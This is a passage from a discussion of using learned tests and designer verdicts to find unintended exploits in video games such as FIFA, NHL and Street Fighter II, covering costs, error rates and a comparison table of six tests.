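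4. The search uses the result to avoid acceptable plays and look for more of the unwanted kind.
5. The designer judges the new plays, starting with those about which the program is least certain.

Parts of this already exist. Fuchs and colleagues let playtesters list approved strategies before a search begins. JWalk, a tool for testing ordinary software, gradually builds a specification by proposing properties that a piece of code seems to have for the tester to confirm. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) reviews research on programs trained to act as oracles. For games, Luo and colleagues report a program that learned to recognise faulty surface textures with 86.8 percent accuracy on generated pictures.

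The most obvious drawback is the time it takes designers to judge plays. At two minutes per play, 500 verdicts take almost 17 hours, or twice that if two designers judge every play to reveal disagreements. The next balance patch will make some of the verdicts out of date, and the program cannot identify which ones.

A designer's verdict on whether play was intended can be wrong. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people checked rules that Daikon had inferred from Java programs and misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Those rules were abstract statements about code, and a designer watching a replay may do better, but a program that learns from mistaken verdicts will repeat the mistakes on similar play.

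The texture program also wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of normal pictures. At that rate, a search that produced 10,000 acceptable plays would give 670 false alarms to the designers, who would have to find the few real exploits among them.

The choice of measurements limits what the program can learn. If it records only the type and position of a shot, as RAID does, it cannot learn to tell a skilful backhand from an easy one, however many verdicts it is given. Someone would have to notice the omission and add a measurement, which is part of the work that learning from examples was supposed to avoid.

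A search can also exploit errors in a learned test for unintended play. Luo and colleagues note a similar problem with learned simulators, whose errors a policy can exploit. If the test wrongly counts long runs along the touchline as unintended, the search will return hundreds of them. The designers can correct the error by judging a few of these runs, but only if they keep reviewing the results.

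This effort is easier to justify for a series that returns every year with similar faults. Verdicts on kick-off goals from FC 26, for example, would have been a useful start for FC 27. Designers of a new game would start with few examples and would probably do better to sort the search's results by hand. In both cases, the program learns mainly about plays similar to its examples, so designers still need to check some of the plays it labels acceptable.

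Even for three well-documented plays, the six tests give different answers:

| Test | Winger play (FIFA 99) | Goal without a shot (NHL 26) | Combo (Street Fighter II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a written rule | No known rule | No known rule | Yes, if every hit must be blockable |
| Is unrealistic | Only when repeated | Depends on how the puck goes in | No clear standard |
| Succeeds too often | Yes | Depends on the limit | Yes, once the first hit lands |
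| Is too simple for what it wins | Probably not | Not measured | Not at first, because the timing seemed too hard |
| Departs from normal play | Probably | Probably | At first, but not later |
| An expert rejects it on sight | No, if seen once | No published verdict | No, the team kept it |
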